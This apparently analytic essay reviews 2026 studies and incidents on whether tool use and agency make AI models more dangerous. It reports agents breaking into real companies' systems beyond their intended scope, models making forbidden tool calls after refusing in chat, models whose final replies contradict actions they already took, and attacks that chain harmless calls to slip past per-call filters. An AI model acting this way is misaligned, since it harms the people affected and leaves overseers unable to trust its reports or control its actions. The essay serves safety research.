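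To find the reason, Takehi and colleagues gave some models a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture unchanged. The models failed to refuse about as often with the fake tool (34.2 percent) as with a real one (34.0 percent), so what the tool showed them hardly mattered. Repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6 percent, which suggests that the models failed partly because the harmful request had less influence once other material followed it.

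Failures were also more common when a model had called more tools. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models chose how many tools to call, and a model about to refuse has little reason to zoom in first.

These tools could only examine a picture, and every run ended in a written answer. The experiment therefore shows only that working in steps made the model more likely to give harmful help. It did not test what the model might do with that help.

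*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request was posed both as an ordinary chat question and to a model with tools for things like wiring money or changing a student's grade. Rules written in code flagged forbidden uses of the tools, such as skipping a required approval. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to a forbidden tool call when the model had tools (last column of the table).

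| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Made a forbidden tool call | Made a forbidden call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The last column can only show changes for the worse, since it starts from requests the model had refused. The first two columns are less alarming. Three of the five models made forbidden calls on a smaller share of harmful requests than they had failed to refuse in chat. That comparison is crude, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to a criminal, and a model that makes no forbidden call may still write something harmful. Command R made a tool call on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls broke a rule.

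The study shows that a model's refusal in chat is a poor guide to what it will do with tools, but not that tools made these models more dangerous overall. The wording also differed, since the chat questions never mentioned tools and the other versions named the ones to use. The systems were barely agents, with no memory or planning module, and the five models are small or old by current standards.

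Gupta, Saha and colleagues also report a result that may help explain why refusals in chat fail to carry over to tool use. They found a pattern of activity inside each model that differed between harmful and harmless requests and was associated with refusing. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and the weaker it was, the more likely the model was to make a forbidden call. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented 13 to 90 percent of the forbidden calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then called no tool at all.

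Larger models have a related problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, for up to ten turns with simulated tools. All six sometimes made a tool call and then, in their final reply, refused to make it. In one case a model said it had to follow data protection rules after it had requested patients' records and exported a document. Such refusals occurred 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool.

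Software that blocked the forbidden calls reduced leaks of private information, but the models attempted such calls just as often. Cartagena and Teixeira compare what a model says with what it does in the same run, so their results can't show whether a single answer would have been safer. They also cite an older, more relevant experiment in which a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model had refused in chat. There too, people had reworded the requests for the agent.

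They also cite work on attacks that combine individually harmless tool calls into a harmful sequence. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and a filter that checks one call at a time would miss them.

Refusing less often matters only if a model can then do the harmful task. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single exchanges with longer runs on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. Models that didn't refuse generally did real harm within the test rather than failing at the task, so not refusing is a reasonable stand-in for harmful action. But the single exchanges and longer runs had different prompts and tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra steps.

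Overall, working in steps seems to make models somewhat more compliant, and the best estimate of the increase is Takehi and colleagues' 5.7 points. The effect isn't larger in the stronger models. In their experiment, it averaged 7.0 points for models with downloadable weights and 4.2 for the proprietary ones, which refused more often to begin with. The multiplication idea can still hold because it is about damage, and a strong model that complies slightly more often can do far more with each opportunity.

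A test of damage would need a different design. Researchers could give one model a set of harmful tasks in a simulated company, let it act by itself in half of the runs, and have people carry out its written advice in the other half. The difference in damage would measure fairly directly what agency adds, but it would also depend on how skilled the people were, since an expert may need only the advice to do the same damage.

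### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). These agents fit all four of the weak notion's criteria.

This case belongs in the empty row for machines that escape human control. It supports the narrow claim that such machines will be agents, because a program that gives one answer and stops would have needed somebody to carry out the work. It is also the table's only case of serious misbehaviour by a system that clearly meets the classic agent criteria.

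The incident doesn't show that meeting the criteria caused the harm, since Kasbah's agents also met all four and did no serious harm. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the testing was normal and that the models' capability was what had changed. The case fits the multiplication idea well, but a single incident can't show how much agency and capability each contributed.

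Experts also disagreed about whether the agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said they hadn't: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, although he didn't mean that the model had developed malicious goals. Woodward's view might suggest treating OpenAI and its agents as one unit with one goal, but this would obscure the fact that nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen the break-in.

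In four similar incidents, Claude models got into real companies' systems during security tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. The same model in a correctly isolated test would have scored the same on any list of agent properties, but it would not have reached any real company's systems.

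Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The resulting rate of about one incident per 120 million transcripts means very little, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. The count may also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and the total excludes another incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing.

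### A machine designed not to be an agent

If danger from loss of control requires both capability and agency, one could try to keep the capability and remove the agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose doing this with Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. They worry that AI agents trained by current methods may deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as preserving themselves, and they think the evidence for this is strong enough to justify precaution.

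Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would produce theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Suppose someone asks whether a drug will help a patient. One theory, with a probability of 70 percent, implies a 90 percent chance that it will, while a rival theory, with a probability of 30 percent, implies a 20 percent chance. The inference machine would weigh both theories and answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 percent, rather than adopt the likelier theory and answer 90 percent.

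Such a system would score about the same as a language model that gives a single answer, and for the same reasons. But beyond a low score, Bengio and colleagues want a system whose training gives it no reason to slant an answer in order to influence what happens. A language model, by contrast, learns partly by imitating people and partly by pleasing them. The agent criteria only describe what a system does, so they can't show whether it has a reason to slant its answers.

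They see two main uses for Scientist AI. It could help researchers, including AI safety researchers, and it could act as a guardrail on agents that other people build anyway. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if the chance was too high. In Gray Swan's test, for example, an agent deleted a file another team was using. If a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent had put the chance that somebody still needed the file at 30 percent, it would have blocked the deletion. Weld and Etzioni's softbot had a similar check, but it needed a definite fact, while Scientist AI would need only a probability.

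The proposal does much less to prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues list misuse by malicious people among the risks of unchecked AI agency, but people can also misuse a system that has no agency. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs accurate answers, and a system built to explain the world truthfully would be good at giving them. Preventing this requires limiting who can ask or filtering questions and answers, as it does with an ordinary language model.

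A user could also easily turn such a system into part of an agent. They could ask it which action would best advance some goal, have a simple program carry out the answer, then report the result and ask again. The question-answering system would be unchanged, but the loop around it would sense, act and pursue a goal for as long as it ran. Whether Scientist AI stays non-agentic therefore depends partly on the people who have access to it.
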